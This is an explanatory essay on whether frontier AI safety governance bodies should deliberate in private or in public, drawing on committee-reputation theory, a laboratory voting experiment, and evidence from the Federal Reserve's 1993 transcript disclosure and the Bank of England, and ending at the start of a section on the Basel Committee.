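# Confidential versus public deliberation in frontier AI safety governance bodies

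## What can be kept confidential, and what secrecy or publicity might change

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, referred to here as developers, train them. Several kinds of bodies now write safety rules for developers or check whether developers follow those rules. Governments run AI safety institutes, which test models and study their risks. Developers have set up industry forums, such as the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange safety information. Drafting groups turn broad legal duties into specific commitments, as one did for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. Outside evaluators examine developers' models, sometimes from inside the company.

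Each of these bodies has to choose what to discuss in private and what to publish. Confidential deliberation means discussion whose content outsiders cannot see, whether or not they learn the resulting decision. Supporters expect it to make members speak more frankly and to lead companies to accept firmer commitments and keep them. People who distrust it expect developers to shape the rules unobserved. Both groups could be right, since a committee can be frank in private and still serve the industry.

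Most of the relevant theory comes from economists who study expert committees and political scientists who study bargaining. It describes specialists with careers to think of, deciding on behalf of a public that knows less. That situation is close enough to AI governance for the theory to be useful, though it was not developed for AI.

### Five things to hide or publish

It is common to call a body secret or open, as if there were one switch. There are at least five:

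1. The evidence, such as test results, incident reports and details of how a model works.
2. The discussion, meaning the arguments and doubts that members put to each other.
3. Who said what, including how each member voted.
4. The decision, with whatever reasons the body gives for it.
5. Later compliance, that is, whether a developer went on to do what it had agreed to do.

A body can announce that it has cleared a model but keep the tests confidential, or publish the tests but not its deliberations about them. It can also keep nearly everything confidential. The United States comes close to this with its framework for testing models before release, whose terms the government has declined to publish.

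The reasons for secrecy differ from one kind of information to another. Prat (2004), in the economic theory paper *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes a "third-party rationale" from an "agency rationale". The third-party rationale applies when the public cannot learn something without an enemy or competitor learning it too, which is why voters accept military secrets. The agency rationale is that people who act on someone else's behalf sometimes act worse when that person is watching. For an AI body, the third-party rationale covers much of the evidence, such as an unfixed flaw in a model's safeguards, but hardly any of the votes. The agency rationale covers the discussion and the names, but gives no reason to hide a test result. Neither does much to justify hiding whether a developer kept its word, although a compliance report may contain details that would help a thief.

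For each of the five items, a body must also choose when to disclose it and to whom. In *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, the former central banker Kevin Warsh (2014) recommended different disclosure rules for different parts of the committee's two-day meeting. He said the Bank should announce the decision, the reasons and each member's vote as soon as practicable. The minutes, which the Bank released about two weeks later, should convey the gist of the first day's debate. The Bank should publish transcripts of the second day, when members state and defend their positions, after five to ten years. It should make no recording of the first day, when members try out ideas and drop them. Warsh wanted different delays because markets need to understand a decision at once, but nobody can judge whether it was a good one until its effects are clear.

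The principle of delayed disclosure seems sound for AI bodies, but a five-year delay, though reasonable for interest-rate decisions, is probably too long. Several generations of frontier models would be released in that time, and few people would still be using the system that the decision concerned.

A body can show its material to members only, to a regulator, to legislators or to everyone. Intermediate audiences are attractive because a regulator with full access can punish a developer without making secrets public. The public then has to trust the regulator and needs some way to check on it.

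The best-known arrangement is the Chatham House Rule, named after the London international affairs institute that created it. People at a meeting may use the information they receive and share it with anyone at any time, but they may never reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. Hosts who find this too loose can hold a meeting "off the record" instead. The rule protects a member who voices an awkward doubt, but not her employer's trade secrets, since anyone present may repeat them without attribution. It also hides whether a speaker worked for a developer, which is the fact an outsider would most want when judging an argument against a safety rule.

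### Reputation inside a committee

Economists have examined the agency rationale mainly through "career concerns", the wish of experts to look competent to people who may later hire, promote or simply admire them. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, gave the standard model. Employers do not know a manager's ability and infer it from her results. Her future pay follows their estimate, so she has a reason to work hard even without a contract that rewards it. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, restate the result as a formula. The manager raises her effort until the cost of a little more of it equals

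Σ βˢ · h_ε / (h_t + s · h_ε), summed over future periods s = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Here β is the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one, h_t is how precisely observers already know her ability, and h_ε is how precisely her output reveals it. Publishing a record of her work raises h_ε, which makes every fraction in the sum larger, so she works harder. This is the discipline effect, in which members prepare better because outsiders will see their work. A long career raises h_t and shrinks the fractions, so newcomers should respond more to publication than veterans do.

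Besides effort, a committee needs its members to report what they believe, and in Prat's model making decisions visible can discourage this. In his example, a fund manager must choose between established companies and small technology firms, and each is equally likely to be the better choice. Half of all managers are able. An able manager always recognises a coming technology boom, but when none is coming her hunch is no better than a coin flip. The other managers' hunches are never better than a coin flip. If investors see only the returns, managers do best by following their hunches, and they choose correctly five times in eight. If investors can also see the portfolio, a manager's choice could reveal her hunch. Three in five managers whose hunch favours technology are able, against one in three of those whose hunch favours established companies. No manager wants to reveal a hunch for established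 companies, so they all choose the same portfolio whatever they privately think. They are then right only half the time, and investors cannot tell who is able.

In Prat's model, the manager conforms to the audience's picture of a clever person. Reviewers on an AI body could therefore lean towards finding dangers or towards keeping calm, depending on which the audience expects of clever reviewers. Prat's remedy concerns the timing of disclosure. Publishing results is always safe in his model, and publishing choices becomes safer the more visible their results are, because the outcome may then expose a manager who fakes a hunch. He notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom-of-information law, gives citizens no right to information about a decision until the government has implemented it.

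*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) extends the argument from one expert to several. In its model, competent people see the same facts in the same way, so open disagreement suggests that someone is incompetent. Once a committee has decided, all its members therefore want to appear united, including those who argued the other way. This causes the conformity effect, in which members suppress dissent because outsiders will see it. If a bold step requires everyone's agreement, taking it also proves that everyone agreed, while not taking it might mean that they disagreed. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore lean towards the bold step even when they should not take it.

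Meeting in secret does not stop members from worrying about their reputations, because outsiders still see the decision, and the people members most want to impress may be in the room. Visser and Swank recall the White House meetings that approved the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The meetings were secret, but the historian Arthur Schlesinger still kept his objections to himself because he feared that the heads of great institutions would think a college professor presumptuous. A junior evaluator who hopes to work for a developer represented at the meeting is in a similar position.

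The economist Gilat Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, shows that decision makers who want to build a reputation may also contradict the received view, or the advice of others, more often than their information warrants. Publicity strengthens whichever tendency an expert already has, whether to conform or to exaggerate her disagreement. That tendency depends largely on how confident she is in her own ability. Experts who are unsure of their ability conform, while confident ones want to be seen disagreeing, because merely agreeing cannot show that they knew better.

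### A worked example

This example, with invented numbers, shows how these effects combine. A member of a review body thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. Delaying its release does 10 units of good if it is dangerous and 2 units of harm if it is not, and her colleagues will agree to a delay if she asks for one. The expected benefit of speaking up is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, so she should speak up even though she thinks the model is probably safe.

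Now suppose the public can see who raised the alarm, and a false alarm would lower her reputation by 3. Her expected loss is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, which is more than 1.6, so she stays silent and the body loses a warning worth having. If being right would also raise her reputation by 3, she expects to gain 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The total is then 1.6 − 2.1 + 0.9 = 0.4, so she speaks.

In private, she speaks whenever the chance of danger is above about 17%. The penalty for being wrong raises that threshold to about 33%, and adding the reward for being right lowers it to about 28%. Publicity would make her speak too readily only if the reward were more than five times the penalty. She would then call for delays expected to do more harm than good, a crude version of the exaggerated dissent in Levy's model.

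The discipline effect appears once she can prepare. Suppose a week of extra testing before the meeting would settle the question. In private, the week raises the expected value of her contribution from 1.6 to 3, a gain of 1.4, because she would ask for a delay only when the model is dangerous. In public, with 3 at stake either way, the week takes her from 0.4 to 3.9, a gain of 3.5. If the work takes effort equivalent to a loss of 2, she does it only when outsiders will see the result.

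The outcome therefore depends on whether she is ever credited for being right, and for AI safety there is some reason to doubt that she will be. A delay that turns up no fault looks like a false alarm, and if the developer quietly repairs a real fault during a delay, outsiders will not know unless the body publishes the evidence. A body that reveals names and hides test results may produce the worst of the three cases, the one in which she stays silent. One way to offset this is to penalize silence as well. If a later record will show that she said nothing about a model that did harm, and this would lower her payoff by 3, the arithmetic is the same as for a reward of 3.

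### Secrecy and openness in the laboratory

Real people partly follow this logic. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, ran an experiment at ETH Zurich with 132 students in groups of two voters and one observer. The voters had to decide whether a jar was red or blue, with each colour equally likely. Each voter had a one-in-four chance of being well informed, meaning she knew the colour for certain. Otherwise, she saw a ball that matched the jar 55% of the time. The two could talk before voting, and the group's answer was blue unless both voted red. Voters earned money only by persuading the observer that they were well informed. In different versions of the experiment, the observer saw only the group's decision, the decision and the votes, or both of these and the whole conversation. The shares of wrong decisions were as follows.

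| What the observer saw | Blue (the default) was correct | Red (the change) was correct | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Decision and votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Everything | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

The damage came from voters who would not change their minds. A voter who knows the colour never switches, so switching in front of the observer reveals that a voter is poorly informed. When one voter knew for certain that the jar was red and the other had drawn a blue ball, the pair decided wrongly 45% of the time if the observer could see everything, but never if the observer could see only the decision.

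Fehrler and Hughes found that publishing the votes harmed the exchange of information almost as much as publishing the whole conversation. They had not expected this, because their theory predicted that keeping the discussion private would be enough to protect that exchange. The result casts some doubt on the common compromise of closed discussion and open voting.

The table also shows that openness cut errors nearly in half when the default was correct, because watched voters seldom agreed to depart from it. The effect of publicity on an AI body therefore depends heavily on the body's default. If a model goes ahead unless all members object, publicity should mean fewer delays, and if it waits until all members approve, publicity should mean more. This prediction is uncertain, because *Decision making in committees* (Levy, 2007) concludes instead that secret voting favours the status quo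 and published votes make reform more likely. In Levy's model, however, members vote without first sharing what they know. Members of AI bodies generally do talk first, so the Zurich design seems the closer match.

The experiment could show the harms of publicity but not the discipline effect, because the students could not prepare and gained nothing from getting the answer right. The balance may differ where experts can prepare. Hansen and colleagues found both effects in the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, and judged the discipline effect to be at least as strong as the harms.

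### Bargaining and promising in public

Many AI bodies bargain, unlike expert committees, whose members share a goal and disagree about the facts. When a government and a developer settle the wording of a safety commitment, or rival developers agree on a shared standard, each side answers to the people it represents. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, argues that negotiators posture when those people can watch. A representative who makes concessions in public may look disloyal or weak, so she holds out longer than she privately thinks sensible, and talks that could have succeeded break down. He finds support for this argument in disputes over opening parliaments to the public in the eighteenth century and, later, over whether the European Union's Council of Ministers should deliberate in the open.

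Once the parties have a deal, publicity may instead help them keep it, because breaking a public promise is embarrassing. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, gave the first direct evidence for it, using experiments inside opinion surveys. Across a wide range of circumstances, respondents thought worse of a leader who made a threat abroad and then backed down. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, point out that if the public is punishing inconsistency between words and deeds, it should also punish broken promises, not only abandoned threats.

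What holds for presidents may not hold for companies. A president faces voters, while a developer faces customers, investors, employees and journalists, and it is not clear that these groups would notice a broken promise or that their disapproval would do the developer much harm. The mechanism also requires a promise definite enough to break and an audience that can tell when the developer has broken it. A pledge to "take safety seriously" is too vague to break, and if compliance stays secret, the audience cannot tell whether the developer has kept even a precise pledge.

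Negotiating in private and publishing the resulting commitments has real merit, but by the time the text appears, the parties have settled everything an excluded group might have objected to.

### The best case for each side

The argument for confidentiality is that experts need to think aloud, which includes admitting they may be wrong, changing their minds and conceding points to rivals. The Zurich voters did this less when someone was watching. The US Supreme Court made a similar argument in the 1974 Watergate case, writing, in a passage that Prat quotes, that people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen discusses Onora O'Neill's stronger claim that experts who must justify themselves to the public conceal their actual reasons and invent others, in which case even a complete public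 record would be false.

Requiring a committee to meet in public may not make its deliberation more transparent. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, argue that such a committee will reach its decision in a private meeting beforehand and then stage agreement in public. Some evidence is also dangerous in itself. Together, these points make a serious argument for keeping the discussion, the names and some of the evidence secret, but not the decision or information about compliance.

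The strongest case for publicity concerns people who are excluded from the talks. Private talks seem to make agreement easier, but an agreement can be good for everyone who signed it and bad for others. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of disputes at the World Trade Organization, argues that confidential consultations let governments strike deals that disadvantage other countries. Agranov and Tergiman saw something similar in the laboratory in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*. Subjects who had to compete used private channels to seek favours from whoever held power, and outcomes became more equal when all communication was made public.

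Nearly everyone is absent from AI governance deliberations, but developers, who have the most at stake, are usually present. They also know more about their models than any official does, so a body that refused to listen to them would write poor rules. This makes it hard to recognise capture, in which a rule-making body is steered towards the interests of those it is meant to regulate. A body may drop a requirement because a developer showed that it would not work, or because the developer found it expensive, and the published rule looks the same in both cases. Outsiders can tell the two cases apart only by examining the evidence, the drafts and the record of who asked for what.

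### Four questions for every case

These arguments support different conclusions and apply to different items, so a general verdict on secrecy is unlikely to be useful. We can instead ask four questions of each body.

Candour is members' willingness to voice doubts, bad news and dissent to one another. Does confidentiality make members of this body more candid, or are the people they fear offending already present?

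Binding force is the degree to which a commitment changes what a party does when keeping it is burdensome, whether or not it is law. The test is what a developer did once a commitment became burdensome, and whether secrecy or publicity affected what it did.

Checking for capture means finding out who could influence the rules before outsiders saw them, whether the changes made in that period favoured the developers, and, if so, whether there were good reasons for them.

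A body is accountable when outsiders can learn what it did, demand reasons and impose consequences. Accountability can fail at any of these steps. For example, a body may publish a great deal without anyone having the power to question or sanction it, or it may answer fully to a regulator whose own conduct nobody can see.

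## Central banks: what happened when rate-setters' debates were published

The best evidence on these questions comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets short-term interest rates in the United States and never planned to publish its debates. It consists of the Federal Reserve Board's governors, of whom there are up to seven, and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. All of them speak at its closed meetings, normally held eight times a year, but only twelve have a vote at any one time.

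### The tapes of 1993

From the mid-1970s, staff of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) taped its rate-setting meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. The staff recorded over them only after typing a nearly word-for-word transcript of each meeting, and they kept copies of the transcripts in the archives.

Most members learned this on a conference call on 15 October 1993. Congressman Henry Gonzalez was angry that the Fed told the public so little while sensitive information leaked to the markets, and the House Banking Committee was holding hearings on the Fed's openness. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, warned the committee against publishing a verbatim record. He said that members tested ideas on each other, rejected many of them and changed their minds as evidence emerged, and that they could not do this if their half-formed ideas would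 soon be public. He feared the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". According to Hansen and colleagues, Greenspan was evasive at first about the transcripts. As the pressure grew, the Fed agreed to publish the old ones with a five-year delay. It did not formally extend the policy to new meetings until February 1995, but members could expect it to do so from November 1993.

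Researchers value this episode because the change came from outside the committee and surprised almost everyone, and the same people spoke before and after it. A body that opens its meetings voluntarily may do so because its debates are already going well or badly, so researchers cannot separate the effects of openness from the reasons for it. The Fed already published minutes and individual votes, so the change exposed the discussion itself and who said what.

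The evidence still comes from only one committee and one date, and other things changed at about the same time. In February 1994 the Fed began announcing its decisions in a statement right after the meeting. The Clinton administration also appointed governors with more academic backgrounds, who may have talked differently whether or not their words would be published.

### Spoken dissent

Votes on the Fed's rate-setting committee understate how often its members disagree. Under Greenspan, members voted against the decision about 7.5% of the time, but in the discussion they disagreed with his interest-rate proposal about 30% of the time. The second figure comes from Ellen Meade, a longtime Fed economist, who read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each member agreed with Greenspan, wanted a higher rate or wanted a lower one.

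Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared dissent at 72 meetings from those years, before and after the transcripts came to light. Members voiced less dissent afterwards. In their 2004 working paper, Meade and Stasavage reported this decline for both the interest rate and the "bias", the committee's indication of which way it was leaning on future policy. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, examined deliberations over a longer period, 1970 to 2008, and also found less dissent on average once members knew that outsiders would read their remarks.

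The size of the decline depends on how one measures it. Hansen and colleagues inferred each member's willingness to dissent from the subjects she talked about, and found no significant change for the average member. A simple comparison of the two periods could also mislead, because the early 1990s included a recession and the later years did not, so members may have had less to disagree about later. Even if publicity did cause the decline, it could have done so in more than one way. Fehrler and Hughes point out that two research teams have used the same change in the Fed's deliberations to support different theories of how reputation affects a committee.

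### Turning transcripts into data

Hansen and colleagues tried to get around these problems by measuring much more than dissent and by comparing members with one another. They took all 149 regular meetings of Greenspan's tenure, from 1987 to 2006, which contain about 5.5 million words, and analysed them with a topic model. This is an algorithm that sorts words into themes without being told what the themes are. Each topic is a list of words with weights, and each speech is a mixture of topics. The model assumes that

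share of word v in a speech = Σ (share of topic k in the speech) × (weight of word v in topic k), summed over all topics k.

Suppose a member devotes 60% of her remarks to inflation and 40% to trade. If the word "price" has a weight of 5% in the inflation topic and 1% in the trade topic, it should make up 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.4% of her words. The algorithm works backwards from the words people used to find the topics and mixtures most likely to have produced them. The researchers chose 40 topics, most of which were easy to recognise as inflation, trade, commodity prices and so on. They then used Meade's record of dissent to identify the topics that best predicted whether a member would disagree with Greenspan.

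They also analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members report on the state of the economy, usually from material they have spent weeks collecting, and Greenspan said little. In the policy discussion, he spoke first and set out what he wanted to do, and the others had to respond, partly by improvising.

Their first comparison covers the 19 members who were serving when the transcripts came to light, over the four years before and the four years after. The second asks whether newcomers changed more than veterans did, as the theory of career concerns predicts. For each measure of speech y, such as the number of questions asked, the researchers estimated

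y = member's own average + average for that meeting + η · experience + φ · (experience × after 1993) + error.

The first term accounts for some people always talking more. The second removes whatever affected everyone at a particular meeting, such as a recession. Experience is the number of years a member has worked in the Fed, and η captures how people's speech changes as they gain it. φ shows whether experience mattered more or less once members knew about the transcripts. For numbers quoted in the economic discussion, φ was −0.21. So if a member had 20 years' less experience than a colleague, her use of numbers rose by about four more per meeting than the colleague's, or roughly half the earlier average.

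The table gives the main results as percentages of the average before November 1993. "Newcomers" means the extra change among members with 20 fewer years of experience.

| | Economic discussion: everyone | Economic discussion: newcomers | Policy discussion: everyone | Policy discussion: newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | no clear difference | +30% | no clear difference |
| Separate statements | no clear change | no clear difference | −16% | −34% |
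| Questions | no clear change | no clear difference | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |

After 1993, members spoke at greater length, interrupted each other less and used more figures. They also made fewer separate statements, but some of that drop may be due to the Fed lightly editing its transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short interjections. Editing could explain a decline for everyone, but not why the number of statements fell further for newcomers, unless the editors cut newcomers more heavily.

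In the economic discussion, newcomers also moved away from their colleagues' subjects and raised new ones, which suggests that they had prepared more. In the policy discussion, they kept to a narrower range of subjects, and their estimated probability of voicing no dissent rose by about three percentage points more than that of veterans. The dissent result is fragile, since it is not statistically significant in a model with 70 topics or when Meade's original labels are used. The clearest sign of the conformity effect is the fall in newcomers' questions, which a study that counted only dissent would miss.

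The pattern held up in several checks. When the researchers ran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost no differences between newcomers and veterans. The effects were somewhat larger when they left out the four members who had learned about the transcripts earlier in 1993.

### Did the committee decide better?

Greenspan was partly right about the part of the meeting he cared about most, but members also came better prepared. To judge which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured influence. They reasoned that if a member's remarks contain more information, her colleagues should take up her subjects later. They compared what each person talked about in the economic discussion with what everyone talked about in the policy discussion that followed. They also compared one meeting's policy discussion with the next.

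The method resembles the one Google used to rank web pages. In effect, each member gives credit to colleagues whose earlier subjects match her later ones, and credit from an influential member counts for more. In an invented example, the chair of a two-member committee gives 30% of the available credit to a newcomer and keeps 70%, while the newcomer gives 80% to the chair and keeps 20%. The newcomer's score must then equal 0.3 times the chair's score plus 0.2 times her own. If the scores add up to 1, she gets 0.27 and the chair gets 0.73. If the chair gives her 40% instead, her score rises to 0.33.

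After 1993, newcomers' influence on the whole committee rose relative to veterans', by between 2% and 7% within meetings and between 1% and 6% from one meeting to the next, depending on the measure of similarity used. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan's subjects at the next meeting rose by between 2% and 12%. This mattered because the committee rarely did anything he opposed. If conformity had been the stronger effect, newcomers' remarks should have become less informative, giving their colleagues less reason to pick up their subjects. Hansen and colleagues therefore concluded that the discipline effect was at least as strong.

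This inference may not hold, because the measure records only that a newcomer mentioned a subject before Greenspan did, and she may have mentioned it because she expected him to. A member who became better at guessing the chair's next concern would score as more influential, although she was conforming. This objection applies less to the comparison within meetings, because newcomers were moving away from their colleagues' subjects in the economic discussion. It applies more to the comparison between meetings, which uses the policy discussion, where newcomers were becoming more like everyone else and the results for Greenspan are strongest. A colleague might also take up a subject to argue against what the newcomer had said.

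Measuring influence does not show whether the interest rate was right, and Hansen and colleagues say their findings do not show that American monetary policy improved. The comparison with veterans also cannot detect an effect that was the same for everyone. If publication had made all 19 members equally timid, researchers using this method would have attributed the change to the meetings rather than to publication.

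Iaryczower and colleagues address the quality of decisions directly, but this requires stronger assumptions. They built a mathematical model of the committee and fitted it to members' actual recommendations. In the model, the right policy is to stimulate the economy in a recession and restrain it in a boom. Some members always know which is happening. The rest have imperfect information, and each leans towards higher or lower rates and wants outsiders to think she is one of those who know. The researchers then estimated how often members would have recommended the right policy if the committee had always expected publication, and how often if it had always expected secrecy.

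Publication produced better recommendations in recessions and worse ones in booms, with an overall advantage for someone who regards the two kinds of error as equally bad. The advantage arose because members who wanted to look competent hid their personal leanings and imitated an unbiased expert, which usually did more good than conformity did harm. Preparation played no part in this result because the model leaves it out. For an AI body, the equivalent would be a member who always favours delay, or always favours release, and who becomes more even-handed because people will read what she said.

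The two studies differ on which members felt the pressure. In the model, publication made governors conform more and regional presidents conform less, and the typical governor cared more about reputation. Hansen and colleagues got stronger results when they left the governors out, which suggests the presidents were more sensitive. The findings could both be right, because the model covers what members recommended and Hansen and colleagues studied how they talked. Still, the difference is a reason not to rely too heavily on either explanation of the mechanism.

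### Votes, and the meeting before the meeting

On its face, the voting record suggests conformity. From 1994 to 2013, governors almost stopped casting dissenting votes, while regional presidents continued to do so. Lacker (2024), a former president of the Richmond Reserve Bank, took a later period of few dissenting votes and increasingly similar public statements as strong evidence that the range of views among Fed officials had narrowed.

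Meade's figures are a reason for caution, since members often disagree aloud and then vote with the majority. The governors may also have had a particular reason to vote with the majority. Laurence Meyer, a governor in the late 1990s, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor separately in the week before a meeting, explained his view of the economy and said which way he was leaning. The governors worked in the same building as Greenspan, while most of the presidents were hundreds of miles away. By the time of the recorded meeting, a governor might already have objected in private and either won a concession or given up.

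Greenspan had worried that publication would drive honest discussion into such pre-meetings. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires many federal bodies to decide in properly announced meetings. The Act does not bind the rate-setting committee, but the committee follows similar rules. These rules discourage a secret gathering of all 19 members, but not a series of one-on-one conversations. Hansen and colleagues argue that pre-meetings do not explain their results, because the effects grew stronger when they excluded the governors, the people Greenspan visited.

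Pre-meetings are not obviously harmful. If members can still speak frankly in them, perhaps a committee can publish its formal meetings without losing anything. The version of Fehrler and Hughes's Zurich experiment with public votes and private conversation tests this. When one voter knew that the jar was red and the other had drawn a blue ball, private conversation cut wrong decisions from 45% to 23%. It helped much less when both voters were poorly informed and had drawn different colours. If the jar was red, those pairs decided wrongly 76% of the time with private conversation and 83% without it, compared with 54% when their votes were also secret.

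The students were fairly honest even when the observer could see everything. Only about 8% of the poorly informed voters lied about the colour of their ball, and another 10% or so declined to reveal it. They found it harder to act on what they had heard while the observer watched, and talking privately beforehand does not remove that difficulty if the vote is public.

Pre-meetings also leave people out. Greenspan's visits gave him a chance to persuade the governors one at a time, without the Reserve Bank presidents there to answer him. On an AI body, a developer's representative could make such visits, and a public record of the formal meeting would then show a consensus but not how it came about.

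### The Bank of England's unrecorded day

The Bank of England has tried to keep the benefits of preparation while still letting members think aloud in private. In August 2015, after Warsh's review, it committed to publishing transcripts of the second day of each rate-setting meeting, when members read out prepared explanations of their positions, with an eight-year delay. The first day, when they argue freely, remains off the record.

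Hansen and colleagues regard publishing only the second day's discussion as a sensible application of their findings. Members have done their thinking by then, so publication should suppress little, and the prospect of eventual readers should make them argue more carefully. Publishing the first day would risk the sterility that Greenspan feared. At the Fed, however, members prepared their remarks for the economic discussion and improvised in the policy discussion, so the evidence supports publishing prepared material, whatever its subject. An AI body that copied the design would publish the written assessments that members bring to a meeting and keep confidential the conversation in which they question each other about them.

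The main objection is that the real argument is not recorded. A member might arrive on the first day convinced that the committee is about to make a mistake, then change her mind by the second. The transcript would contain only a well-written defence of the majority view. Nobody could later find out whether new evidence had persuaded her or the governor of the Bank had worn her down, and she could not prove that she had given a warning. Research like that on the Fed would also be impossible, because it relied on staff records of the improvised discussion.

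If frank discussion will move to a private setting anyway, a private meeting that includes every member is better than a round of visits to selected offices. A body could also record the first day and seal the recording for much longer. The European Central Bank published no minutes before 2015 and had planned to release them after 30 years. But members would know that the recording existed, and the events of 1993 showed that politicians can force the release of records that were meant to stay sealed. A body that promises its members a sealed record needs a rule about who can unseal it, and members need to believe that the rule will be followed.

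The eight-year delay greatly weakens the transcripts as a means of accountability. By the time they appear, most of the members will have left, and outsiders can do little more than revise their opinion of them. For more immediate accountability, the Bank relies on its minutes and published votes. The delay may be tolerable for a committee that explains itself to Parliament and the press throughout the year, but it would be a poor arrangement for a body that published only delayed transcripts.

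### Warsh at the Federal Reserve

Warsh, who wrote the Bank's review, became chairman of the Fed in May 2026 and now leads the committee that most of this research describes. In June, Hays reported in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that Meade expected Warsh to want more open debate inside the Fed's meetings. His changes so far have made the Fed quieter in public, but they mostly concern how much it tells financial markets about what it may do next, rather than how much it discloses about its debates.

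At Warsh's first meeting as chairman, in June, the committee cut its statement to 132 words, down from 341 in April, and removed all "forward guidance", or hints about future interest rates (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). Warsh thinks markets have come to depend too much on such hints. He has also shortened the question-and-answer part of his press conferences from about 45 minutes to about 30, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026, *美联储重磅改革落地*). Other officials may make up for some of the lost communication, since those other than the chair have been speaking in public more and more often for decades (Campbell, 2026, *Warsh's push to pare back Fed communications has real limits*).

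Warsh has argued that policymakers who spent too much time on guidance found themselves constrained when they had to decide. The committee could legally ignore its guidance at any meeting. If guidance still constrains members who would prefer to do something else, then a public statement can bind the people who make it, at least when traders are watching and will react within minutes. Warsh considers this a defect, since new information may have made the old plan wrong. People who want AI developers to keep their safety pledges hope that public statements will bind developers in the same way.

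The Fed appears not to have changed how it publishes records of its deliberations. No public report up to early December 2026 describes a change to the minutes or to the five-year delay for transcripts. At the end of October, Robert Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, was still asking the Fed to speed up the release of the transcripts and the Tealbook, the staff's confidential briefing on the economy and the policy options (Koroes, 2026, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*). The Fed's practice could still change, because one of the five task forces that Warsh announced in June is reviewing its communications. Warsh hoped that most of the five would finish by the end of the year (Reuters, 2026, *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations*).

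Warsh has changed what some of the committee's meetings are for. On 28 October he announced that the committee would set interest rates at seven meetings in 2027 and six in 2028, instead of eight, and would use the others to discuss long-term strategy. Gerlach (2026), in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*, notes that the law requires at least four meetings a year but does not specify how often the committee must decide on rates. At the first strategy meeting, due on 26 and 27 October 2027, the committee will neither vote nor issue a statement. Warsh described the calendar as an institutional choice that affects the quality of discussion and, eventually, of decisions. He thinks members should have time to reconsider large questions as well as respond to the latest data.

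This resembles the Bank of England's first day, in that members can explore an idea without having to defend a position on interest rates by the end of the meeting. But the Fed has announced no plan to stop recording. If it keeps its present rule, outsiders will be able to read the October 2027 discussion about five years later, and newcomers will know this as they speak. The experience of 1993 suggests newcomers will bring plenty of figures and ask fewer questions than they would like.

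### Where AI safety decisions differ

Rate-setting committees and AI review bodies both consist of specialists who must act on uncertain evidence and can do harm by moving too early or too late. But no regulated firm has a seat on the rate-setting committee. Although commercial banks have a strong interest in its decisions and elect some of the directors of the regional Reserve Banks, whose boards appoint the Reserve Bank presidents, nobody speaks for a commercial bank at the meetings. The Fed's transcripts therefore contain little evidence about regulatory capture. They show how members behave in front of a powerful chairman. On an AI body that includes developers, the powerful person in the room may represent a company whose model is under review, and publication would expose that company's arguments as well as the experts' doubts. The studies of the Fed could not measure this benefit of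 openness.

Rate-setters also answer almost the same question every few weeks. Later inflation and unemployment figures give some indication of whether they were right, so over several years an attentive reader can learn whose judgement to trust. AI bodies decide less often, about systems that differ from one another, and outsiders may never learn whether a delay was justified. A member's record therefore reveals less about her ability, so publication should improve preparation less than it did at the Fed. There is no equally clear reason to expect publication to cause less conformity.

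Members also need evidence to prepare with. Newcomers at the Fed who wanted to impress future readers could ask a large staff for more statistics, and they evidently did. An evaluator whose information about a model comes mostly from its developer may have no more data to request, even knowing that the transcript will be published. Publishing a safety body's discussions without giving its members better access to evidence could bring the harms seen in the Fed's policy discussion and few of the benefits seen in its economic discussion.

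Finally, the committee does not need anyone else's agreement to put its decision into effect, because the Fed moves market rates with its own operations. An AI safety body usually has to get a developer to do something the developer would rather not do, and a group of governments has to get each member to act at home. Interest-rate committees therefore offer almost no evidence about whether private discussion makes that kind of compliance more likely. Bank supervisors offer much more, because they negotiate common rules and then have to apply them in their own countries.

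## The Basel Committee: bank rules negotiated in private

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the international standards for how much capital banks must have. Central bank governors from the Group of Ten industrial countries founded it in 1974. It is based at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel and now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all of them central banks or bank supervisors. Commercial banks are not members, but they care about the committee's decisions and know more about their own risks than any supervisor does. The committee's agreements have no effect in a member's country until that country puts them into law. A group of governments writing safety rules for AI developers would face much the same conditions.

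Capital is, roughly, the money a bank has from its shareholders and past profits, which can absorb losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks tend to want less of it than supervisors do, because borrowed money is cheaper. The main rule sets a minimum for the ratio

regulatory capital ÷ risk-weighted assets.

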